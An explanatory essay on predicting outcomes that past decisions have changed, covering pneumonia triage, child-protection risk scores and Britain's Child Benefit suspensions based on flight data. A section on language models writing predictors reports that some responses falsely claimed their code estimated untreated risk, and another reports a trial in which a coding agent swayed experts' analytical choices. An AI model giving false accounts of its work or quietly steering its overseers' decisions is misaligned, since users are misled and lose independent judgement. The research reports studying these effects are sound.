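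Retraining on the newest records wouldn't fix the problem. After a year of following the first model, the records would show a death rate of 20% for patients with asthma and 6% for the others, so the next model would send the asthmatic patients back to intensive care. A year later, the recorded rates would be 5% and 10%, and the ranking would reverse again, even though each model would accurately reflect the previous year's death rates.

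### When untreated patients can stand in for the rest

In the invented hospital, a model trained only on ward patients gets both untreated risks right. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, set out the assumptions that make this work. Consistency means that the recorded outcome of an untreated patient is what would have happened to that patient without treatment, and that treating one patient doesn't affect another. Ignorability, which they call exchangeability, means that among patients with the same X, knowing whom doctors treated reveals nothing more about who would have died untreated. Overlap means that every kind of patient the model will score had some chance of going untreated. Then

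E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

Ignorability gives the first equality and consistency the second, while overlap ensures that there are untreated patients to average.

The consistency assumption may not fully hold for intensive care. If admitting one patient fills the last bed, the next patient's treatment changes too. "Without intensive care" may also mean a well-staffed ward in one hospital and a crowded corridor in another, in which case Y(0) has no single definition.

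Ignorability is harder to defend, because doctors know things about patients that the records leave out. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, give the examples of a doctor who sees a test result in real time and a social worker who hears something over the phone. Suppose the doctors in the invented hospital kept asthmatic patients on the ward only if they were breathing comfortably, and 5% of these patients died. A model trained on the ward records would estimate a 5% risk of death for asthmatic patients, against 10% for everyone else. The attempted repair would then reproduce the original mistake, and a larger dataset wouldn't reveal it unless someone had recorded how the patients were breathing.

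Analysts can at least check overlap by counting patients. If the hospital had sent every asthmatic patient to intensive care, the ward records would contain none of them. The software would still estimate a risk for asthma by extrapolating from other patients, and its output might not show this. Coston and colleagues suggest filtering out cases where the past decision was nearly certain, since the decision-maker already knows what to do with them. This is sensible if the finished tool does not score those cases, but a triage tool that scored every pneumonia patient would have scored the asthmatic ones too.

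Overlap failed more completely for the project's original question of whom to send home, because all the patients in its records had been in hospital and there were no outcomes for pneumonia treated at home. The apparently safest patients had a death rate below 1.5% with hospital care. Using that rate to send people home assumes that hospital care had made little difference to those patients.

### Calls to a child-abuse hotline

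Coston and colleagues tried this approach on more than 30,000 calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide after each call whether to investigate the family, and an investigation can lead to services that make another report less likely. X covered more than 1,000 facts about the call and the people involved, T was the decision to investigate, and Y was whether someone reported the child again within six months. Like the outcomes that other child-protection scores predict, a second report is an imperfect measure of harm. Earlier work had predicted whether the county would remove the child from home, but that outcome exists only for investigated families, so it can't show what the risk would be without an investigation.

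In the same data, about 25% of cases led to another report. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, estimate that the rate would have been 30% if the county had investigated nobody and 20% if it had investigated everyone. Staff investigated about half the calls, so the formula gives 30 − 0.5 × 10, or 25, which matches the rate in the data.

Coston and colleagues trained one model on all the calls and another on only the calls that staff had not investigated. Models are usually tested against all the recorded outcomes, and on that test the first model looked better and the second seemed to overestimate risk. In the invented hospital, the same test would penalise a model for giving asthmatic patients a risk of 20%, because only 6.5% of them had died.

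Testing on uninvestigated calls alone produced a tie. But those calls aren't typical, because staff are more likely to investigate when the alleged abuser has a history of abuse, and a long history gives a model more information. The invented hospital's ward patients aren't typical either. Of the 1,000 on the ward, 110 (11%) died, but if nobody had received intensive care, 15% of all 2,000 patients would have died.

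The researchers therefore used a method called doubly robust estimation. It starts with a prediction for everybody and corrects it using the errors among untreated cases, giving more weight to cases of a kind that seldom goes untreated. Suppose an analyst of the invented hospital starts by predicting 11% for everyone:

- Of the 100 asthmatic patients on the ward, 20 died, which is 9 more than predicted. Only one asthmatic patient in ten stayed on the ward, so each counts for ten, and the correction is 90 extra deaths.
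- Of the 900 other patients on the ward, 90 died, which is 9 fewer than predicted. Nine in ten of them stayed on the ward, so each counts for about 1.11, and the correction is 10 fewer deaths.

The net correction is 80 deaths among 2,000 patients, or 4 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 11% to the correct 15%. The method is called "doubly robust" because it works if either the predicted outcomes or the estimated chances of treatment are right.

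On this test, the model trained on uninvestigated calls did better. The ordinary model underestimated risk, and its worst errors were on families that had few later reports because the county had intervened and helped them. It rated these families as low risk, so a county that followed it would stop investigating the kind of family it had helped most.

Doubly robust estimation also depends on ignorability, so it can't detect the effect of anything staff knew but didn't record. As a further check, Coston and colleagues looked at what social workers did later. They expected the highest risks among children removed from home, followed by families who were offered services, other investigated families, and those never investigated. The model trained on uninvestigated calls produced this order, but the ordinary model placed more high-risk cases in the uninvestigated group than in any other.

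If each model had flagged half of all calls, roughly the county's actual rate, the ordinary model would have caught just over half of the cases that ended in a child's removal, and the other model would have caught 73%. In predicting removal, the ordinary model scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The other model scored a modest 0.62. These comparisons assume that social workers judge risk competently, so a model could score well by reproducing the workers' mistakes.

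Decision dependency can also distort checks for fairness. Coston and colleagues imagine a model that perfectly predicts which pupils would fail an exam without tutoring. Tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who is tutored passes. The records then show that some boys passed after the model predicted they would fail, so the model appears to raise more false alarms about boys than about girls. If a school tried to correct this by flagging fewer boys, it would withhold help from pupils who needed it. In the Allegheny data, Black families were more likely to be investigated, and the usual test made the better model look poorly calibrated by race, although the doubly robust test found it well calibrated. Coston and colleagues prove that equal rates in the records guarantee equal untreated rates only under conditions that rarely hold, and show that standard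 fairness corrections can widen the gap in untreated rates.

### Asking a language model to build the predictor

Analysts now often ask large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to write this kind of code. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would detect decision dependency. They tested six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. The three tasks were to predict repeat reports to a child-abuse hotline, the health-care costs of patients who might join a care programme, and the earnings of people who might join a job-training scheme. In each task, the correct target was the outcome that would occur without the intervention.

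Every request described the problem, explained the data columns, including the one for the past decision, and showed ten example rows. The request came in seven versions, with guidance ranging from none to full instructions, and each model answered each version 30 times per dataset. A response counted as correct if its code trained only on untreated cases, if it gave treated cases zero weight and reweighted the others, or if it trained on all cases with treatment T as an input and set T to 0 when predicting.

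The table shows the rate of correct code for four of the seven versions, with the older models first and the newer models second.

| Guidance in the request | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 23% | 0%, 2% | 20%, 78% |
| Plain description of how the decision affects outcomes | 51%, 100% | 57%, 99% | 51%, 99% |
| Formal target and ignorability assumption | 93%, 100% | 96%, 100% | 99%, 100% |
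| Target, assumption and procedure | 99%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% |

Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. With the plain description, the older models averaged 51% in child welfare because three were right almost every time and three almost never were. With no guidance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote correct code in 24 of its 30 child-welfare responses, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

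Nevertheless, 28 of those 30 responses from GPT-6 Astra contained an explanation of the problem. Across the newer models, 57% of unguided responses in child welfare, 40% in health care and 14% in employment described decision dependency in prose but didn't deal with it in the code. Many of these responses, including 63 of the 86 in child welfare, included a warning that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. If somebody reads that warning, a model that predicts the recorded outcome is arguably a fair answer, since the unguided request had asked for a model of repeat reports.

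False assurances are more dangerous. The code in one response trained a model on every child's recorded outcome, but the response told the user that the model could rank cases by their risk if nobody investigated. When the request described the setting, 8.1% of the older models' responses claimed to estimate the untreated outcome when their code did not or, in two cases, when they described the code wrongly. Only 2 of the newer models' 1,350 responses made such a claim. When told to train only on untreated cases, almost all of the models did so, but only 2.4% of the older models' correct responses and 21% of the newer models' named any assumption the method depends on.

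Zhang and Coston read the code but didn't run it, so "correct" here means that the procedure was suitable, whether or not its predictions would be accurate. Another language model scored the responses. In 105 responses from the main sample of newer models, it agreed with a human about the code in 104 but about whether the prose acknowledged the problem in only 95, so the figures for prose without matching code are less certain. The child-welfare and health-care records were artificial. In the health-care data, under 1% of patients had enrolled in the programme, so ignoring enrolment would change the average prediction very little, though it could matter more for the kinds of patient who often enrolled.

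The original studies may also have been in the models' training data. Zhang and Coston suspect that this helped with the employment data, which are famous in research on cause and effect. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because related sources were named in 26% of the newer models' health-care responses but under 2% of their employment responses. Even a correct answer on the health-care task would have predicted cost, which is a flawed measure of need.

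### Whether experts would overrule the agent

A careful analyst could catch these errors by questioning the model's choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an AI agent still decides what to measure. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with potential outcomes.

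The participants used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to judge whether an advisory programme for an imaginary farming cooperative worked. They had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible answers. For the outcome measure, they could use crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A coin flip determined which answer each agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that answer, and participants didn't know its preference had been assigned.

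Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. On the outcome measure, the figure was 92%. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* (2026), participants who had taken a side before hearing the agent's view switched in 60% of cases where the agent disagreed and in 6% where it agreed.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation to extend or end the programme, and this effect could have been due to chance (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). But the earlier choices had shaped the calculations behind that recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of recommendations from the agents' assigned preferences on those four choices alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common answer. Afterwards, more than half of the participants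 rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* (2026) reports that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so the trial probably overstates how much agents sway analysts in ordinary work. Both answers to each question were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. Analysts might resist more when an agent proposes something plainly wrong, such as training on outcomes that treatment had changed, but the trial didn't test that. It also doesn't show that analysts would do better alone. Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent, and six of them made serious errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. Those 11 had less experience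 on average, so the comparison can't show how much the agent helped.

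## Child protection: agency action used to measure harm

Child-protection agencies seldom know which children are being hurt. Abuse and neglect mostly happen at home, many incidents go unreported, and children often remember them poorly or selectively. An agency that wants a computer to rank children by the danger they face therefore has no label for danger. Developers have mostly used records of the agency's own actions instead.

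### What the agency's records can stand for

A call to an agency's hotline can lead to an investigation, then to services for the family or, much less often, to the child's removal from home. A model could predict any of these steps, but each measures harm only under certain assumptions.

Using a new report as the label assumes that people report harm wherever it occurs, and that most reports concern real harm. The law often requires teachers, police officers and doctors to report suspicions, so there will be few reports about a child who sees few professionals, even if the child is being harmed. Custody disputes can also lead to many reports, whether or not a child has been harmed.

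Using an investigation or a confirmed finding of maltreatment to measure harm assumes that staff choose the right families to visit. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, calculate that most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had already appeared in a report that the agency didn't investigate, so having no investigation or confirmed finding on record is weak evidence that a child is safe.

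Removal is a more serious step, so it is less likely to follow from a trivial complaint. But it happens only if the agency has found the child and has somewhere to put them, and usually only if a judge agrees. Removal also depends on the agency's earlier decisions, since effective help can keep a child at home. The pneumonia deaths depended on treatment in much the same way.

### A national alert system in Latin America

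In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe a system that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country they cannot name because of confidentiality obligations. Their organisation, Eticas, audited the system in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry responsible for social and family policy. The model uses 280 variables from seven official sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Every month it produces priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the highest-scoring 5% of children.

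The system's stated purpose is to find children whose rights are at risk, and officials present its output as a child's risk of vulnerability. The model actually predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates the child from the family. The auditors found that the developers chose this target from five candidates because the model could predict it best, although it was not the closest to a violation of rights. Many children suffer severe violations without ever entering such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides against it, or the agency never learns of the case. The data do not distinguish a child whom no official has noticed from one who needs no help.

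The developers reported an accuracy of 0.94 on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. This means that if someone picks one child who was later separated and one who wasn't, the model gives the first the higher score 94% of the time. At the threshold for an alert, however, the model caught only 73% of the children who were later separated. About 3 children in every 1,000 are, so for 100,000 children the figures work out roughly as follows:

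| | Separated | Not separated |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 |

Catching 73% of separations with alerts for 5% of children is far better than chance, but about 96% of the alerts concern children who are not separated. Some of these children may be in serious danger and others may be safe, but the label does not distinguish between them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommended telling caseworkers about the 73% instead of the 0.94, so that nobody would treat a child without an alert as safe. Even the 73% covers only separations, and the share of harmed children who receive alerts is unknown.

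The model had 40 variables describing mothers and 15 describing fathers. Children with information about their mother in the data were 2.2 times as likely to be predicted high-risk as children without it. For fathers, the ratio was 0.35. The auditors objected that the model treated the mother's circumstances as the source of risk and the father's as barely relevant, and they recommended rebalancing the data. The ratios alone don't prove the predictions wrong, because actual separations may have followed the same pattern. But if officials deal mostly with mothers and record what they learn, most recorded problems will be about mothers, regardless of who caused them.

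Sparse records had a similar effect for migrants. The model rated children with national citizenship high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, many of whom lack the identification number that links official records. The auditors thought migrant children were more likely to be at risk, but the model had less data on them. The model predicted higher risk for Indigenous children than for others, even though the developers had left out indigenous status. Predicted risk also rose as parents' education and the local area's income fell. The system scored children aged 16 and 17, and those without information on their parents, every month, even though the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing.

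Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard released this anonymised summary six years later. They don't know whether the ministry adopted any of their recommendations, and they assume the system is still running. Their account deserves some caution, because Eticas had publicly warned before the audit that the model would detect poverty, and because outsiders can't check the summary against an unpublished report. But it draws on data that the ministry's other critics have probably never seen.

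### How Allegheny County changed its target

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, whose hotline data Coston and colleagues used, has published much more about its model. Call screeners there have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, so staff use the tool for the other reports, where they can choose whether to investigate. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers about a twentieth of past cases.

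Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes how the developers chose what to predict. They wanted to predict a child's "latent" risk, the chance of future harm if the agency did nothing, but staff had investigated about half the children in the records. Deaths and critical injuries were objective measures but too rare. In almost five years, only 21 children who died or were critically injured had been named in a call more than 50 days earlier. Confirmed maltreatment was also unsuitable because it was not very meaningfully defined for this class of report.

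The developers chose two outcomes to predict, both over two years. One model predicted whether somebody would report a child again if staff didn't investigate, and the other predicted whether a child would enter foster care if staff did investigate. Screeners saw the higher of the two scores.

In late 2018 the county dropped the model for repeat reports. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that the model could give high scores to custody disputes and other situations in which people call repeatedly about the same thing. Reporting was also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model of future reports over-represented Black children. Screeners found its high-scoring cases less worthy of investigation, and it added nothing to the removal model when the developers compared scores with hospital injuries. The developers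 kept removal as an outcome to predict because it shows that child-protection workers were worried enough to take a child away.

The developers acknowledged that a model of removals may predict how the system will respond rather than whether the child will be harmed. To test this, they linked their data to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. After a high-risk report, a child's odds of a hospital visit for injury were 1.73 times those of other reported children. The ratio was 1.89 for non-Black children and 1.41 for Black children, so the score was a weaker guide to injury for Black children, who were already over-represented in reports.

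They also looked at cancer, which maltreatment doesn't cause, and found no strong link with the score across all children. But for non-Black children, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report, with a margin of error from 1.16 to 2.43. Cancer is rare and the estimate is rough, but it raises the possibility that part of the injury result reflects which children use that hospital. The check supports the view that removal, as a label, has some connection to harm, though it is hard to say how much.

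Choosing the label was only one of the developers' judgements. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises a critique by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and their co-authors, who argue that the developers' design decisions work as policy choices that escape democratic oversight. The county's documents give examples. The tool uses the highest score of any child named in the report, so adding a child can raise a family's score but never lower it. When that score is 18 or more and a child in the household is under 16, the software selects an investigation by default, and a supervisor who disagrees has to override it. In 2019 a similar rule covered 24% of reports, and facts about children cannot determine whether that share should have been 24% or 10%.

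The county can reply that it commissioned an ethical review, consulted the community and publishes its methods, which is more than the Latin American ministry did. It also intends the score to complement the screeners' judgment, since they focus on the present allegation while the model predicts outcomes over two years. According to *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (2023), Kawakami and colleagues found that screeners noticed the tool's target didn't match the decision they were making, so they relied more on their own understanding of the family.

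Two findings on race can both be true, despite appearing to conflict, because the studies make different comparisons. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared the tool with the workers using it. They found that following the tool alone would have produced racially biased decisions, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding it. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) cites Rittenhouse and colleagues, who compared workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced. They estimated that, among the highest-risk reports, the gap between Black and White investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points.

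The county's description of the score has also changed. In 2024, the county described it as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge would order the child's removal within two years. The county's current web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. The page doesn't mention a new target. If the target hasn't changed, the county is describing a prediction of court-ordered removal as a prediction of harm.

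New York City appears to have chosen a target closer to actual harm. Defector, drawing on an investigation by The Markup, reports that the city's first model was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended with a child being severely harmed. Its 279 variables include a family's past involvement with the agency, even where investigators found no abuse or neglect.

### How a family's file grows

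Past contact with the agency is a major input to all these models. In the Latin American system, a child was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction if a relative had been through the child-protection agency. Galdon Clavell and Magaard acknowledge that some of this difference may reflect real risk that runs in families, but agency contact can also raise a score by itself.

Suppose a neighbour once complained about family A, and an investigator visited and found nothing wrong. Family B has never come to the agency's attention. Conditions in the two homes are the same, and a teacher now reports both families for the same reason.

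1. The model counts the old visit, which puts family A above the threshold and leaves family B below it.
2. Staff investigate family A and close the report on family B.
3. The investigator sees an empty fridge and a child with untreated asthma. Both homes have these problems, but they enter only family A's file.
4. At the next call, family A's score is higher still. The scores of relatives may rise too, because such models use the records of family members.
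5. If the agency eventually removes family A's child, the removal becomes a label. The next version of the model learns from it that families with earlier visits are dangerous.

The same thing can happen to whole groups. Imagine 1,000 reported families with an agency file and 1,000 without. In each group, 100 families have a problem serious enough to justify removing a child, but the agency can discover it only by visiting. It can make 800 visits a year, choosing families at random within each group. In the first year, staff favour families with a file because they already know them. In the second year, there is a new set of families with the same makeup, and staff follow a model trained on the first year's removals.

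| | With a file | Without a file |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a serious problem, each year | 100 | 100 |
| Visits, year 1 | 600 | 200 |
| Removals, year 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Visits, year 2 | 750 | 50 |
| Removals, year 2 | 75 | 5 |

Families with a file looked three times as dangerous after the first year and fifteen times as dangerous after the second, though the real rate of harm was 10% in both groups throughout. The agency removed 80 children each year, so nobody would see a problem in its totals. The model would even seem to have improved, since having a file now predicts removal much better.

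In real agencies, families with a history probably are at higher risk on average, so the loop would exaggerate a real difference rather than create one. Some children in reports that staff don't investigate also enter foster care. In Allegheny's early data, 5% of them did so within two years, compared with 13% of children in investigated reports. The county also hides the score from investigators and caseworkers, so the score can affect which families they visit but can't directly influence their decision to remove a child.

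Poverty can keep the loop going even if nothing new happens in the family. Defector quotes Richard Wexler, who runs an American child-protection reform group, as arguing that an agency that mistakes a family's poverty for neglect may well make the same mistake a year later if the family is still poor. The repeated mistake would then count as a correct prediction by the model.

Evaluations based on agency records can't easily expose this problem. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), which assessed the Allegheny tool, counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. An agency that took further action in more of the homes it investigated would score well on the first measure, even if it missed harm elsewhere.

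### A trial that used hospital records

Grimon and Mills avoided that problem in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to review new reports and chose to investigate about 30% of them. The first time a household came up, it was randomly assigned to have a risk score for its children either shown to the team or hidden, and it kept that assignment if it was reported again. As in Allegheny, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years, mostly from the family's past contact with the agency. It did not use the current allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Teams did not have to consult the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

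The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which neither the tool's developers nor the social workers had seen. Children without a score averaged 0.166 hospital visits for injury, and the average was 0.034 (21%) lower where teams had access to the score. This difference is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068), and a January 2025 draft by Grimon and Mills had put it at 29%, so its exact size is uncertain. All six types of visit that the researchers had chosen in advance as signs of maltreatment were less frequent where teams had access to the score. An index combining the six was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), although the researchers hadn't specified in advance how to combine them.

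The trial detected no change in new reports or removals. It was too small to show much about removals, but new reports are common, and anyone relying on them to evaluate the score would probably have concluded that it had no effect.

The teams achieved this by picking different children to investigate, not by following the score. They were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the score, and in both groups the investigation rate hardly varied with it. Investigators found an injury on 6% of the children they visited when teams had no score, and on about 11% when teams had one. When teams had the score, the children they decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits later, though that difference is less certain.

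Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on the new allegation. The meeting notes fit this explanation, with more mentions of siblings, custody and recent changes. But the researchers can't rule out that seeing any number at all would have made people look harder at the family's past.

The trial is good evidence that a score built on an imperfect proxy can help people who know what it leaves out, but much weaker evidence that removal is a good measure of harm. Among children whose teams couldn't see the score, those with higher scores did go on to have more worrying hospital visits, so the label has some value, but the trial didn't compare the score with one trained on a different label. It also didn't test sending investigators straight to the highest scorers, which was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and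 Mills estimate that this would have protected children less well than the teams did when they could see the score. The county is also richer than the American average and 92% White, and 17 months with one fixed model is too short to show whether scores would change what goes into the files and so affect later scores.

In a more recent trial, supervisors did act on the risk score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to the score across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Access led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Those children may well have been safer, but reports could also have fallen simply because children in foster care no longer lived with the families being reported. If developers trained a new model on those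 placements, the old score would already have influenced its labels.

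## Child Benefit in Britain: flight records used to show emigration

In the autumn of 2025, Britain's tax authority suspended Child Benefit payments to almost 24,000 families because airline records suggested that the claiming parent had left the country. It later accepted that most of these families were entitled to the payments. Officials had applied a fixed rule to passenger lists, not a trained model. The problems came from their assumptions about what passenger lists show, and from changes they made between testing the rule and using it widely.

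HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, currently £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants must normally live in the UK. HMRC checks this when someone first claims, but it may not hear from the family again until the child is 16, so it can keep paying for years after a family emigrates. HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million through fraud and error in 2024–25, about 2% of spending on the benefit. Undeclared moves abroad are among the most common causes. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, describes how HMRC tried to find claimants who had moved abroad.

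### What a passenger list shows

Airlines must send the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, details of their passengers before an international flight. These data cover everyone who was due to travel, including people who then missed the flight or changed their plans. Britain does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and its data on people arriving are not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. HMRC therefore had no record of who actually crossed the border.

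The Home Office looked for claimants whose flight data suggested an absence of 12 weeks or more. A parent who stayed home ill on the day of a holiday flight could appear to have left. Because the matching used only flights, a parent who flew to France and came back by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel could appear never to have returned. Some travel records were wrong or belonged to somebody else.

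Someone who really is abroad may still be eligible. According to News Sniffer's *Ministers announce clampdown on UK child benefit claims from overseas*, people normally lose the benefit after eight weeks abroad, but government employees posted overseas can keep it, and so can some people who move to European countries covered by Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU. As in CarCorp's search for good leads, officials relied on a chain of proxies. They treated a booking as evidence of a journey, the journey as evidence of an absence, and the absence as evidence of lost entitlement. The Home Office advised HMRC that the data could not establish residency on their own and were only a starting point for enquiries.

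### How a match stopped a payment

The process that HMRC tested in 2024 worked as follows.

1. HMRC gave the Home Office claimants' names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers.
2. The Home Office returned the details of those who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks.
3. HMRC removed some cases, such as claimants who had died or were already under investigation.
4. Experienced staff looked for a current British job in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages, and removed claimants who had one.
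5. For everyone left, HMRC opened an enquiry, suspended the payment immediately and asked for proof of residence.
6. Staff reviewed the replies and either restored the payment or ended the claim. They also ended the claims of people who didn't reply, who could then ask HMRC to reconsider.

Staff had to use some judgement when checking payroll records. A gap in someone's wages might mean emigration or a change of job, and a company director can draw a British salary while living abroad. The check also couldn't help the self-employed, whom PAYE does not cover. But it was the main point at which staff compared the travel data with other evidence before stopping a family's payments.

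The law under which HMRC obtained the data required a pilot. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches from a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The payroll check removed 527 of these (12%) and other checks removed 79, leaving 3,656 enquiries. HMRC judged 61% of those claimants ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took the higher rate as support for suspending payments immediately. It estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in incorrect payments. It also used the pilot to project gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. The Treasury and Cabinet Office usually expect a return of at least £3.

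### What HMRC piloted and what it ran

HMRC presented these results in April 2025 to the cross-government board that reviews such data sharing. At a workshop in May, HMRC's operations, analysis and policy staff decided to move the payroll check to the end of the process. In June, HMRC asked the board to let the scheme become routine, and in July the board gave final approval based on evidence from the process before this change. HMRC had not told the board about the change. No rule required it to, since the board's remit was the data sharing and not what HMRC did with the matches afterwards, but the board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes.

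HMRC moved the payroll check because it judged it too complicated for the temporary staff doing the work. It had meant to use experienced compliance workers from tax credits, a benefit that was closing, but they weren't available in time. *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* (Dunton, 2025) reports that HMRC's head, John-Paul Marks, said removing the earnings checks had "streamlined" the programme. HMRC also told the auditors that it had not automated any decision, because a member of staff made each suspension by hand. Staff did make the suspensions, but they now had little evidence to weigh against the match.

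The workshop also agreed a longer form for anyone whose recorded trip was to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to identify people still eligible under the withdrawal agreement, but it sent the form to all travellers to these countries, whatever their nationality. The letter ran to 14 pages and had 73 questions, compared with 14 questions in the pilot. HMRC did not test the new form or have its own customer-service specialists review it. It can't say how many of the people it wrote to received the longer form, but believes the majority did.

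In the pilot, the Home Office looked for absences over the previous 12 months, but in the rollout it looked back five years. Nobody had decided on this change. The data-sharing agreement allowed it, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants matched was about the same as before. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question a claim because of an absence that had ended before the child was born.

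HMRC began the rollout at the start of August 2025, opening a few hundred enquiries a week. By mid-September it had opened about 2,000, most of them still unresolved. The pace then rose quickly, from 1,438 new enquiries in the week of 15 September to 5,240 in the week of 20 October. By then, families had been calling in growing numbers for a fortnight and the press had begun to report their cases. *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, published by The Detail, credits that outlet's reporting and the Guardian's with exposing HMRC's reliance on faulty records, including unused airline bookings. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October.

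### Flying home through Dublin

A family from Belfast might fly to Spain for a fortnight and take a cheaper flight home to Dublin. The airline reports the outward flight to the Home Office because it leaves from the UK. The return flight lands in Ireland and the family drives home across the land border, so the passenger data show a departure with no return. After 12 weeks, the parent meets the rule for a suspected emigrant.

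The gap was already known, and the National Audit Office describes it as a documented limitation of data on the Common Travel Area, within which British and Irish citizens can move freely. Yet HMRC applied the same rule to Northern Ireland as to the rest of the country. Marks (2026), writing to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September, reports that HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants there and found 744 of them (90%) eligible.

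Northern Ireland accounts for little of the overall error rate because it supplied only about 3.5% of the enquiries. Excluding it would raise the share of claimants found ineligible by about one percentage point. The case matters more for judging the pilot. If Northern Ireland made up the same share of the pilot's matches, it supplied about 145 of them, probably enough for a separate analysis to reveal a problem that the pilot's average of 61% could not show. HMRC has since acknowledged that it could do more to analyse how the risk varies between groups of claimants.

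### Why the counts disagree

The pilot's 61% is not directly comparable with the 38% of claimants in the first rollout whom HMRC had judged ineligible by April 2026. The pilot's figure excludes everyone whom the payroll check had already removed, while the rollout's includes such people because HMRC suspended their payments before running the check. To make the two stages comparable, the National Audit Office counted every match that HMRC investigated.

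| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Judged eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Judged ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet settled | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Removing the 5,327 payroll cases from the rollout gives a similar result. HMRC judged 49% of the remaining claimants ineligible, compared with 61% in the pilot, so roughly half of the apparent drop from 61% to 38% comes from when HMRC made the check. But the timing mattered to families. HMRC suspended payments to 1,411 people in the pilot who proved to be eligible, and to at least 14,156 in the rollout, about ten times as many from fewer than six times as many matches.

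The other half of the drop is harder to explain, because the figures can't separate the possible causes. HMRC attributes it to a concession made in late October, when it began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. It also thinks that the simplified payroll check it reintroduced was less rigorous than the original and favoured claimants. The auditors agree that the telephone route probably lowered the standard of evidence. The longer search period may also have produced worse matches, because someone who spent part of 2021 abroad has had years to come home and find a job. That would fit with the payroll check having removed a larger share of claimants.

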